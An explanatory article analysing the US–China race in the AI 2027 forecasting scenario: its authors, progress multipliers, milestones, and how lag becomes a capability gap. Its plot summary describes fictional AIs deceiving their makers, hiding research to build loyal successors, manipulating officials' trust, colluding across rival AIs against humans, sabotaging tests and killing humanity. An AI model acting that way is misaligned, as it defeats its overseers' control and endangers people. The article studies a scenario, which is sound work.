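# The US–China AI lead in the AI 2027 scenario

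## The scenario and its two contenders

*AI 2027* is a scenario with a dated timeline of how artificial intelligence might develop over the rest of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, released it on 3 April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems. They improve so fast during 2027 that by December they far surpass the best humans at every kind of cognitive work. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind.

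That narrow lead drives much of the plot. In October 2027, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers, and a main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is close behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops and rebuilds its AI on a design that humans can monitor. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They added the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from roughly the same premises.

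### Authorship, method and standing

Four people wrote the content: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard computer science student specialising in AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite their text in a livelier style. Lifland described the division of labour in AXRP's *50* (2026), an August 2026 episode of an AI safety interview podcast. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, who supplied much of the vision. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, Dean worked part-time on the computing power and security forecasts, and Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last.

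They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached an ending they scrapped the draft and began again. They also drew on comments from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are four-hour simulation games for 8 to 14 players. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, play opens in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and China has stolen it. The games can teach something about how people behave when a lead is narrow, but they aren't evidence that the lead would be narrow, since the rules put China close behind from the start.

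The scenario draws on five background forecasts, collected on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page. One projects the supply of compute, the computing power of chips suited to training and running AI. The timelines forecast estimates when AI will outperform human coders, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The other two cover the goals that advanced AIs might end up with and how well companies can protect their models and research secrets from spies.

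Lifland told AXRP that the authors finished most of the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the story. They did the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when changing the story's pace would have meant rewriting most of it. The takeoff forecast did influence how they spaced the stages of AI progress relative to one another, but otherwise these two forecasts were, in Lifland's words, mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". The dates in the story were therefore not the output of a model. An error in the takeoff forecast weakens the authors' argument for those dates but doesn't automatically change them. Agreement between the story and the forecast doesn't independently confirm either, because both depend on the same people's judgment.

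The year in the title was the authors' mode at publication, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year can still have a low probability. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives later dates for their medians, the points by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. At the launch, Alexander told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of the futures the team had in mind. The authors have since moved their dates several times, first later and then earlier, and the AI Futures Project titled its update of 10 November 2026 "Looks Like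 the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in the preface to *AI 2027* that "much of this is guesswork", but they considered some parts more speculative than others. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress departs from those trends, and they thought it plausible that events would run up to about five times slower or faster than they wrote. The two companies' starting positions are therefore less speculative than nearly everything that happens to the lead afterwards.

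### OpenBrain and DeepCent

OpenBrain stands for whichever American company is ahead. In late 2025 it is building the largest datacentres in the world, and AI 2027 places the other companies 3 to 9 months behind it. The scenario has a single clear leader partly because of when it was drafted. Lifland recalled that OpenAI seemed to be in front when work began in early 2024, and the authors assumed that this would last. The field looked tighter by the time of publication, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have affected every later chapter.

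DeepCent is also a composite. Kokotajlo and his co-authors regarded DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, as serious Chinese contenders and invented a company to avoid picking one. By mid-2026 DeepCent does impressive work with few chips (all of China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute) and is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models, no further behind than some of OpenBrain's American competitors had been. The Chinese leadership then commits to AI and starts to nationalise the research. Over the following year the country's best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, so one private American company is competing with something close to a Chinese national programme.

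Kokotajlo and colleagues put the gap at six months, although public releases suggested much less. DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025 and rivalled OpenAI's o1, which had appeared only the month before. In a footnote, they explain that they thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, and so presumably had something about as good as R1 internally well before it released anything. The six-month figure is therefore a judgment about what each company has internally, which nobody outside can check directly.

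The figure has held up reasonably well. The AI Futures Project called it "basically right" in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). It cited an analysis that put the Chinese lag at about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but suspected that the true lag was longer. A four-month lag would have implied that a Chinese model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview existed by then, and the project did not believe that one did.

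### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with one number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, which means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI assistance as its researchers would make in 1.5 weeks without it.

The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for turning compute into capability. AI also improves because companies use more compute, and AI 2027 attributes about half of recent progress to each. When OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, overall AI progress is therefore only about five times faster than it otherwise would be.

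The multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Much of their time goes to experiments that take hours or weeks to run, and an AI that writes code instantly does not make the chips run any faster. In their more formal treatment, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supposed that AI coders might speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold and guessed that research overall would then go about five times faster, which gives a multiplier of about five.

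The multiplier is also relative to what humans alone would achieve from the same point. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4. Suppose that human researchers have been halving that cost every year, and that AI then takes over the research with a multiplier of 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, but not for long, because the easy improvements run out. If humans would have hit hard limits after another five to ten years, the AIs hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days. Progress can therefore be very slow even with a multiplier of 100, if humans alone would by then be making almost none.

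Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company's multiplier against the same baseline, which is the human staff and compute that OpenBrain would have had if its past growth had continued. They did this so that a company's multiplier would not shoot up merely because it had dismissed its obsolete researchers. DeepCent's multiplier therefore measures how good its AIs are, but doesn't account for its having fewer chips to run them on, so two companies with equal multipliers can still progress at different speeds.

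### Four milestones

AI 2027 divides the path to superintelligence into four steps. The table lists the dates in the race ending alongside the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated, assuming that the first step comes in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed. The multipliers come from AI Futures Project's summary of the story.

| Milestone | In plain words | Race ending | Forecast median (80% interval) | Multiplier |
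|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, faster and in many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every part of AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
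| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

"Faster and in many copies" means that, with 5% of its compute, the company can run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and that each agent on average finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Such a system may still lack research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. OpenBrain keeps its human scientists after March 2027 because it needs their research taste until the second milestone.

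The third is harder to picture because no human is an example of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as an AI that is twice as far above the best researcher at a leading AI company as that researcher is above the company's median researcher, measured in ratios. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, the AI must be nine times as good as the best. Artificial superintelligence is defined similarly, but the definition covers every cognitive task and uses the median professional in each field as the point of comparison. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, officials are talking by December 2027 to an AI that matches the best employee anyone has ever had, at any task, and works a hundred times as fast.

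The story takes nine months to go from the first milestone to the last, a little faster than the forecast's median of thirteen. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting the forecast after they had fixed the story's sequence of events, and that their uncertainty was wide enough to make the two sets of dates almost equally plausible. Their interval for superintelligence, for example, runs from three months after the first superhuman coder to some time in the next century.

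### Lag and capability gap

People who say that China is "six months behind" may mean either the lag or the capability gap, and the scenario depends on the distinction. The lag is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's on the same date.

When both contenders speed up, the capability gap between them can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. Similarly, two cars driving ten minutes apart are 5 kilometres apart when both travel at 30 km/h, but 20 kilometres apart at 120 km/h. The minutes correspond to the lag and the kilometres to the capability gap.

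The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the second driver makes up five minutes on the motorway, the lag has halved, but the distance is still 10 kilometres, twice what it was in town. A report that the follower is fewer months behind therefore does not show whether the capability gap has shrunk unless the reader also knows how fast both sides are progressing.

The lag depends on the follower's speed. A driver who is 20 kilometres behind and can only drive at 60 km/h needs twenty minutes to reach the first car's current position, and falls further behind as long as the first car keeps driving at 120 km/h.

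## How the lead shrinks and grows in the story

DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind by August 2027. In the race ending, the lag then grows to three months. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead entirely and then wins back a small one. The table collects the figures from the narrative, with a blank cell where AI 2027 gives no figure for that date. Most of the blanks are on the Chinese side because the scenario states DeepCent's multiplier only twice.

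| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's share of world compute | DeepCent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | | 1.5 | | | |
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | | | | 12% (all of China) |
| January 2027 | | 3 | | | |
| March 2027 | | 4 | | | |
| June 2027 | | 10 | | | |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| September 2027 | 2 months | 50 | | | |
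| October 2027 | 2 months | | | | |
| Race ending, November 2027 | 3 months | | | | |
| Slowdown ending, October 2027 | | 70, then 20 | | 20% | |
| Slowdown ending, December 2027 | None | | | 50% | 10% |
| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | OpenBrain slightly ahead | 200 | 150 | | |

### China pools its labs

By mid-2026 China has the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the AI Futures Project uses as its unit of compute. That is twice as many as a year earlier, but the supply is a mix of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The chips also belong to many owners, which is the part of the problem that the Chinese government can fix quickly.

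At first China makes the companies share only their ideas, because most of them are busy finishing existing work. By the end of the year they also share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and divide jobs among their datacentres, so that one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. By mid-2026, the DeepCent-led group is using almost half of China's AI compute. More than 80% of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone, a new site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant where the researchers will eventually also live. The remaining compute stays outside the project because it runs things like recommendation systems for social networks, or sits in small clusters too far apart to be much use.

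China is still losing ground on algorithms even as it gathers its chips in one place, because DeepCent's weaker models speed up its research less than OpenBrain's models speed up OpenBrain's. A copy of OpenBrain's best model would greatly reduce this disadvantage. AI 2027 estimates that Agent-1, the model OpenBrain uses for research in early 2026, could make Chinese research nearly 50% faster.

Chinese intelligence is already constantly stealing algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain on a small scale. Its officers think they could steal a whole model too, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's defences will by then be too strong. They wait, and in January 2027 there is a better model to steal. The latest version of Agent-1 doubles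 OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, triples it.

### The theft of Agent-2

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know what it can do, and so do the Chinese spies inside the company. In February 2027, after OpenBrain presents the model to the US government, China steals Agent-2's weights.

AI 2027 doesn't give a new figure for the lag at this point. In one sense it is close to zero, because DeepCent now has a copy of OpenBrain's best model. But DeepCent still can't do research as fast as OpenBrain, because it has about half as much compute. Its chips are also worse on average and of several different kinds, which makes its training code slower and more likely to fail. The AI Futures Project treats these code problems mostly as ones that effort and testing can solve, and therefore as good work for Agent-2.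 Within a month or so, DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs, though it still has less compute.

In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make two algorithmic breakthroughs. One lets a model carry its reasoning forward in a much richer form than written text. The other is a better way to train a model on the results of its own long efforts, so that it learns to reach such results faster and more efficiently. OpenBrain uses both to build Agent-3, a superhuman coder that raises the company's multiplier to 4. The stolen model is therefore a generation old within about a month of the theft.

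The US president responds by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By this time 40% of China's AI compute is in the development zone, and DeepCent has isolated the zone from outside networks and its parts from one another. China had concentrated its chips to get more out of them, and this has also made them hard to sabotage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

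AI 2027 next mentions the lag in August, when it has fallen to two months. The scenario doesn't separate the effects of pooling, the theft and ordinary spying, all of which would shorten the lag. OpenBrain's American rivals offer a rough comparison. In July 2027 they release AIs that approach the coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts their public models about six months behind. In 2026 DeepCent was no closer to the lead than many of these companies, but a year later it seems to have overtaken them, even though together they have about five times its compute. The comparison is imperfect because the American companies may have better unreleased models, and each has only part of that compute. Still, a stolen model is the most obvious thing that DeepCent has and they don't.

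### Two months behind

Between March and September, OpenBrain's multiplier goes from 4 to 50. OpenBrain has automated coding, so it can quickly build training exercises for skills Agent-3 is still bad at, such as research taste and working in large groups. In June it uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% to run the experiments they design. Without the human researchers, the work would go at half the speed. By September the researchers can barely follow it. Agent-4, the next model, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it do a year's worth of algorithmic research every week.

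DeepCent keeps up as well as it does partly because one last spy is still passing on OpenBrain's secrets. American investigators catch the spy in August by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, but by then China knows what Agent-3 can do, how it works and what OpenBrain is planning for Agent-4. DeepCent has also trained the stolen Agent-2 further. Its AIs now provide a multiplier of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain.

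The authors add that DeepCent is going at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. At that rate one might expect the lag to widen quickly, yet it is still two months in September and again in October. DeepCent doesn't have to match OpenBrain's present speed to stay two months behind. It has to cover each stretch of research as fast as OpenBrain covered the same stretch two months earlier, when OpenBrain was a good deal slower. The figures fit this reading, since DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August is the one that OpenBrain had in June. (The capability gap can still grow while the lag stands still.)

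The lag should still grow slowly, as AI 2027 predicts, because the same multiplier produces less progress at a company with fewer chips. In August the White House tightens chip export restrictions. China has also lost its last spy, so it will have to train its own models from then on. DeepCent can't easily repeat the theft that gave it most of its lead over the other followers.

Pooling has given DeepCent far more compute without improving its position relative to OpenBrain. The development zone grows from the equivalent of 2 million H100s in February to 5 million in August, but OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's compute in both months. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the background forecast, helps explain why. Dean estimated that in late 2024 Chinese companies were using about 3% of the world's AI compute to develop advanced general AI, while OpenAI was using about 5%. He expected China's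 total share to stay at around 12% through 2027 but to move into a single national effort, and the leading American company's share to reach 20% as the largest developers took over more of the world's chips. DeepCent's 10% in August is roughly three times the Chinese figure for 2024, and OpenBrain's 20% is four times OpenAI's. Without the pooling, DeepCent would have fallen far behind on compute.

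AI 2027 is slightly inconsistent about how much of China's compute has been pooled by then. In the main text, almost all of it is working for DeepCent, but the percentages in a footnote add up to about three-quarters. The difference is too small to affect the story much.

By August both governments are also planning for a closer race. American officials consider taking the datacentres of OpenBrain's domestic competitors and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. They ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres as a last resort. In Beijing some officials want another attempt to steal OpenBrain's weights. Others want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. It has good reason to want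 one because it is behind and has little prospect of catching up, but the Americans would rather extend their lead.

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to stop using it and have Agent-3 help design a safer replacement. The evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders fear that a pause would give the lead to China. When the committee discusses this in October, those who want to continue argue that the US could protect its lead during a slowdown only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. DeepCent is two months behind, so OpenBrain would lose its lead if a slowdown set it back more than about two months.

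### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick changes that remove the warning signs but don't fix the problem. Then 300,000 copies of Agent-4, working at about 60 times human speed, design and build a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November.

DeepCent is now three months behind. AI 2027 gives no specific reason for the extra month, but it is to be expected from the situation in August. DeepCent still has less compute and can no longer rely on spies, and OpenBrain hasn't slowed down.

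China is desperate for both sides to slow down. Its leader, the General Secretary, understands that an advanced enough AI could make it easy for the United States to bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also persuaded him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous, and AI 2027 describes him as "genuinely scared" by this. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public favours talks. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them.

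In October, the case for continuing was that the lead was too short to risk. In November, the lead is a month longer and China is offering to stop too, yet the Americans now treat the lead as a reason to continue. The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom to act because its members see a chance to beat China decisively. Agent-5 encourages them by making sure they see the evidence most likely to win their trust.

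From this point on, AI 2027 no longer gives the lag in months. In early 2028 the new Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is "mildly superhuman". By the middle of the year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, and its copies have done about a century's worth of thinking in six months. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls Agent-4 "somewhat superhuman" in September 2027. If that means much the same as "mildly superhuman", DeepCent is four to six months behind in early 2028. This is a rough estimate based on two vague phrases, but it suggests that the lag keeps growing after November.

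DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Neither AI shares its makers' goals, and their own goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell their own military the same about the United States. Each government gives its AI more control to keep up with the other. The two countries therefore keep racing, at enormous expense, after their AIs have stopped seriously competing.

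In 2029 the AIs help the two governments negotiate an end to the arms build-up. Both countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want the good of America, China and everyone else, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. It cooperates with humans while it builds up its strength, then kills almost all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030. DeepCent's AI gets some of what it wanted although it was the weaker party, which may be a reason to doubt that such a lead decides very much.

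### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, so they can't coordinate their stories, and brings in several dozen outside researchers to question them separately. The copies contradict one another, and it becomes clear that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AIs work in order to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

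The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. OpenBrain builds it on the same foundations as Agent-2, without the richer form of reasoning introduced in Agent-3. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but it can't plot without the researchers noticing. Research is much slower with Safer-1. Agent-4 gave a research multiplier of 70 by this time, while Safer-1 has only just reached 20, which is less than OpenBrain had in August. DeepCent doesn't slow down, and by December 2027 the two companies have AIs of similar ability.

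Judging by the story's dates, the decision sets OpenBrain back about three months, since its next model, Safer-2, roughly matches the Agent-4 of October 2027 in January 2028. AI 2027's figures fit together well on this point, because a competitor two months behind in October would reach the same level in December or soon afterwards, which is when DeepCent catches up.

#### Merging the American companies

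OpenBrain responds to losing its lead by getting more compute. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives him powers over private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies. Most of their compute goes to OpenBrain. This carries out the plan from August, and it goes smoothly mainly because the companies' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for their chips in return for positions in the merged project.

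The merger raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. American companies have about 70%, but the AI Futures Project assumes that the remaining 20% is too difficult to add because it is spread among small clusters, is needed for essential work elsewhere, or would take too long to secure. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, up from twice as much in August. Centralisation had been China's one advantage in the summer, but the United States has now centralised too, starting with far more chips.

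The extra compute doesn't restore the lead at once. In December the companies are still level, and the AI Futures Project expects OpenBrain to gain only slowly after that. Earlier, a company with fewer chips could sometimes make up for the shortage with brilliant human researchers, and the AI Futures Project cites DeepSeek's V3 model as an example. By the end of 2027 AIs do all of the research in both countries, so DeepCent can no longer catch up this way.

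China's leaders want both sides to slow down, and they consider going to war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, but neither government is convinced the checks would catch the other cheating, and neither wants to appear to give in. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that can report their location, among other things.

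DeepCent meanwhile faces a choice like the one OpenBrain faced in October. It knows about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem, but stopping to find out would put it further behind. The Chinese leadership chooses a safety method that is supposed to be quick and to reduce performance only slightly, though nobody has shown that it works.

#### A small lead again

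By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead. Its new model, Safer-3, gives a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent-1. The ratio between the two companies' multipliers has fallen since August, when OpenBrain's was two and a half times DeepCent's. But the multiplier leaves out differences in compute, and OpenBrain's compute advantage has grown from 2:1 to 5:1 since August, so its real advantage in speed must be considerably larger than 200 to 150.

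American cyberattacks add to the lead. In December the two sides are in what AI 2027 calls a deadlock, but the attacks and the threat of them are already slowing DeepCent by about 25%. Much of this slowdown comes from precautions, such as testing training data many times over in case the Americans have tampered with it. China's attacks slow OpenBrain too, but by less. By February OpenBrain can put hundreds of thousands of AI agents to work on disrupting the development zone, and China's slowdown rises to 40%, again including the effect of precautions. The zone is still hard to break into, so the most promising targets are outside it, such as its chip deliveries and power supply. A year earlier, the first American attempt at sabotage achieved almost nothing.

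The lead is still too short for OpenBrain's safety researchers. In April 2028 the company has a superintelligent model, Safer-4, four months later than in the race ending. Some of the researchers beg for more time to check that its goals are right, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably deceiving its makers and offer to prove it if China will let them examine the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to use older Chinese models to run a set of tests designed by Safer-4. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, but the discussion goes no further.

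In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, admitting that it cares nothing for China and wants resources for its own projects. The two AIs bargain according to their relative strength, which favours the American side, so Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also accept the replacement of the Chinese government with one friendly to the United States, in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. For the public, the AIs draw up a peace treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. As in the race ending, both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed Consensus-1, whose main purpose here is to enforce the secret terms.

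Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the public treaty. As a result, around 2030, China's AIs sabotage the government's attempts to put down pro-democracy protests. A bloodless coup and elections follow, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

### Three to six months, or two

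*Why America Wins*, a later essay by the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, describes China as trailing the United States in the scenario "by 3-6 months through 2028". That range fits the six-month lag in mid-2026 and the three-month lag in November 2027. It doesn't fit the two-month lag from August through October 2027 or the slowdown ending, in which DeepCent catches up completely in December.

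The AI Futures Project's essay doesn't explain the difference. It may be a loose summary, perhaps written with the race ending in mind. A bigger advantage in chips can't explain the longer lag. In the essay, the leading American company has 15–20% of world compute and the Chinese project has 10%. OpenBrain has the full 20% in the story, so the American compute advantage in the essay is the same or smaller.

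The two-month figure is the right one for the events of 2027, because the characters act on it. The difference also matters to the plot, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain takes about three months to rebuild its AI. If DeepCent had been six months behind in October, OpenBrain could have finished that work and still been ahead in January without taking over its competitors' compute.

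## How a lag of months becomes a large capability gap

DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and three months behind in November 2027. The lag has halved, but OpenBrain's AI is much further ahead than before. The takeoff forecast measures progress by the time human researchers would need to make it without AI, a unit that stays the same as research speeds up. A year of that work can be called a research-year. A lab with a multiplier of 10 completes ten research-years in one calendar year, so a one-month lead is worth ten months of human research.

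### How far apart the milestones are

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a company that builds the AI for one milestone but is not allowed to use it. Its human researchers have to reach the next milestone with no extra staff or compute. The table gives the median time they would need, the multipliers at the start and end of each step, and the calendar time in the authors' simulation when the AI could help.

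| Step | Human-only time (80% range) | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

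The story starts a little more slowly than the forecast, with a multiplier of 4 in March 2027 instead of 5. This hardly matters, because the difference over the three months to June comes to two or three months of human research.

The four-year estimate in the first row depends on what a superhuman coder would still lack. If it only needed new training exercises, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed two years for human engineers to build them, or about five if the exercises took far more compute than the ones that had taught it to code. If the missing skill required solving a scientific problem, such as how to learn from much less data, they also guessed about five years. They gave a 15% chance, not shown in the table, that this step takes no time because the first superhuman coder already has enough research taste.

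The nineteen years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the value of an AI's research work by the same factor. They put that total at about 10 research-years when AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher. Matching the best researcher takes another 5, so the total grows by half. The next milestone is defined as twice as far away on this scale, so the total must grow by half and then by half again, from 15 to about 34, an increase of 19.

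The same rule explains why the range is so wide. The authors thought the step from median to best researcher might take from 1 to 25 years. With 1 year, the rule gives 2.3 years for the next step, and with 25 it gives nearly 400. They assumed the last step would take about one and a half further jumps of the same size, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5. This wide range leads to the million-year figure, which they thought was probably too high.

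The calendar times also depend on how the multiplier moves from one value to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the interpolation only as exponential, but their results show that the multiplier grows by a fixed percentage for each research-year completed. On that basis, the second step takes (19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10, or 0.30 years, which matches their figure. If the multiplier grew by a fixed percentage each month, the step would take only 0.19 years. The third step also supports growth per research-year, which gives 0.16 years, compared with 0.11 for monthly growth.

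The three calendar times add up to about nine months, which matches the time from March to December 2027 in the story. The forecast's median for all three steps together is longer, at thirteen months, because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and the medians of such skewed distributions do not sum to the median of the total. Lifland gave a similar example from his newer forecasts in his podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. His median dates for two milestones were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

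### From months to research-years

If DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago, then the gap between them is whatever OpenBrain has done in those two months. In research-years, it is OpenBrain's multiplier summed over the lag:

gap = ∫ m(u) du, from u = t − lag to u = t

Here m is the leader's multiplier, t is today's date, and time is in years. When m is constant, the gap is m times the lag.

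This formula measures the lag as the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level. The follower may take a different number of months to reach the leader's present level. That number will equal the lag on the day the follower gets there, so it is the same as today's lag if the lag holds steady and larger if the lag is growing.

The gaps in the next table are calculated from the multipliers in AI 2027, which does not state the gaps itself. The story gives multipliers only for certain months, so the calculation requires an assumption about how they grow in between. One column assumes that the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each unit of research done, as it seems to in the simulation, and the other assumes that it grows by the same percentage each month. If the multiplier rises from a to b over a time T, the research done is T × ln(b/a) ÷ (1/a − 1/b) under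 the first assumption and T × (b − a) ÷ ln(b/a) under the second.

| Date | Lag | OpenBrain's multiplier during the lag | Gap, growth by research done | Gap, growth by the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | 1.5 | 9 months | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | 25 to 250 | 16 years | 24 years |
| The same, with September and October filled in | 3 months | 25, 50, 70, 250 | 18 years | 20 years |
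| December 2027, race ending | 3 months (assumed) | 50, 70, 250, 2,000 | 65 years | 87 years |

Between mid-2026 and August 2027, China's lag behind the US falls by two-thirds, but the capability gap more than triples. By November 2027, the lag has grown back to half its mid-2026 length, and the gap is about twenty-five times its mid-2026 size.

The first line for November shows how much the assumption can matter. The multiplier rises tenfold in three months, so most of the work is done near the end, and the answer depends on how early the rise comes. But the story gives a multiplier of 50 for September, and the slowdown ending gives Agent-4 a multiplier of 70 in October. These figures narrow the range to 18 to 20 years. The December line is less certain because the story gives no lag for that month and the multiplier rises eightfold in the last few weeks.

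The mid-2026 line is also uncertain because its multiplier of 1.5 dates from early 2026 and may have been higher by the summer, although even a multiplier of 2 would bring the gap to only about ten months. On the other hand, the AI Futures Project later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025.

The capability gap can grow even if the lag stays constant. A follower that stayed exactly three months behind OpenBrain throughout 2027 would be less than one research-year behind in March, about one and a half in June, five or six in September, and nearly twenty in November. Speaking of a two-month lead in a fast takeoff, Lifland told AXRP, "that's a very wide range".

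The same method can check whether OpenBrain does enough research to reach each milestone on time. From March to August, its multipliers add up to a little over 4 research-years, compared with the forecast's 4. From August to November, they add up to 18 to 20, compared with 19. In December, however, OpenBrain gets through only 50 to 70 research-years, while the forecast's median for this last step is 95. The story's pace for this step is therefore somewhat optimistic, though well within the authors' range. The good fit for the earlier steps shows only that the authors' numbers are consistent with one another.

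Research-years measure only progress in algorithms. Growth in compute, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress, does not speed up in 2027, so the AI Futures Project estimates that a multiplier of 4 only doubles the overall pace. In August, OpenBrain is about two and a half years ahead in algorithms, but it has had only two months of growth in chips since June. Together, these equal a little under a year and a half of overall progress at the pace AI companies made when humans did the research. By the same calculation, the gap in November equals nearly ten years.

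#### The gap in milestones

A follower still three months behind in December 2027 would be where OpenBrain was in September, with an AI slightly better than a superhuman AI researcher. It would have done about three of the nineteen research-years that lead to the next milestone, while OpenBrain would have already passed that milestone and reached artificial superintelligence. In March 2027, the same three months would have separated a superhuman coder from a model that made research two or three times faster.

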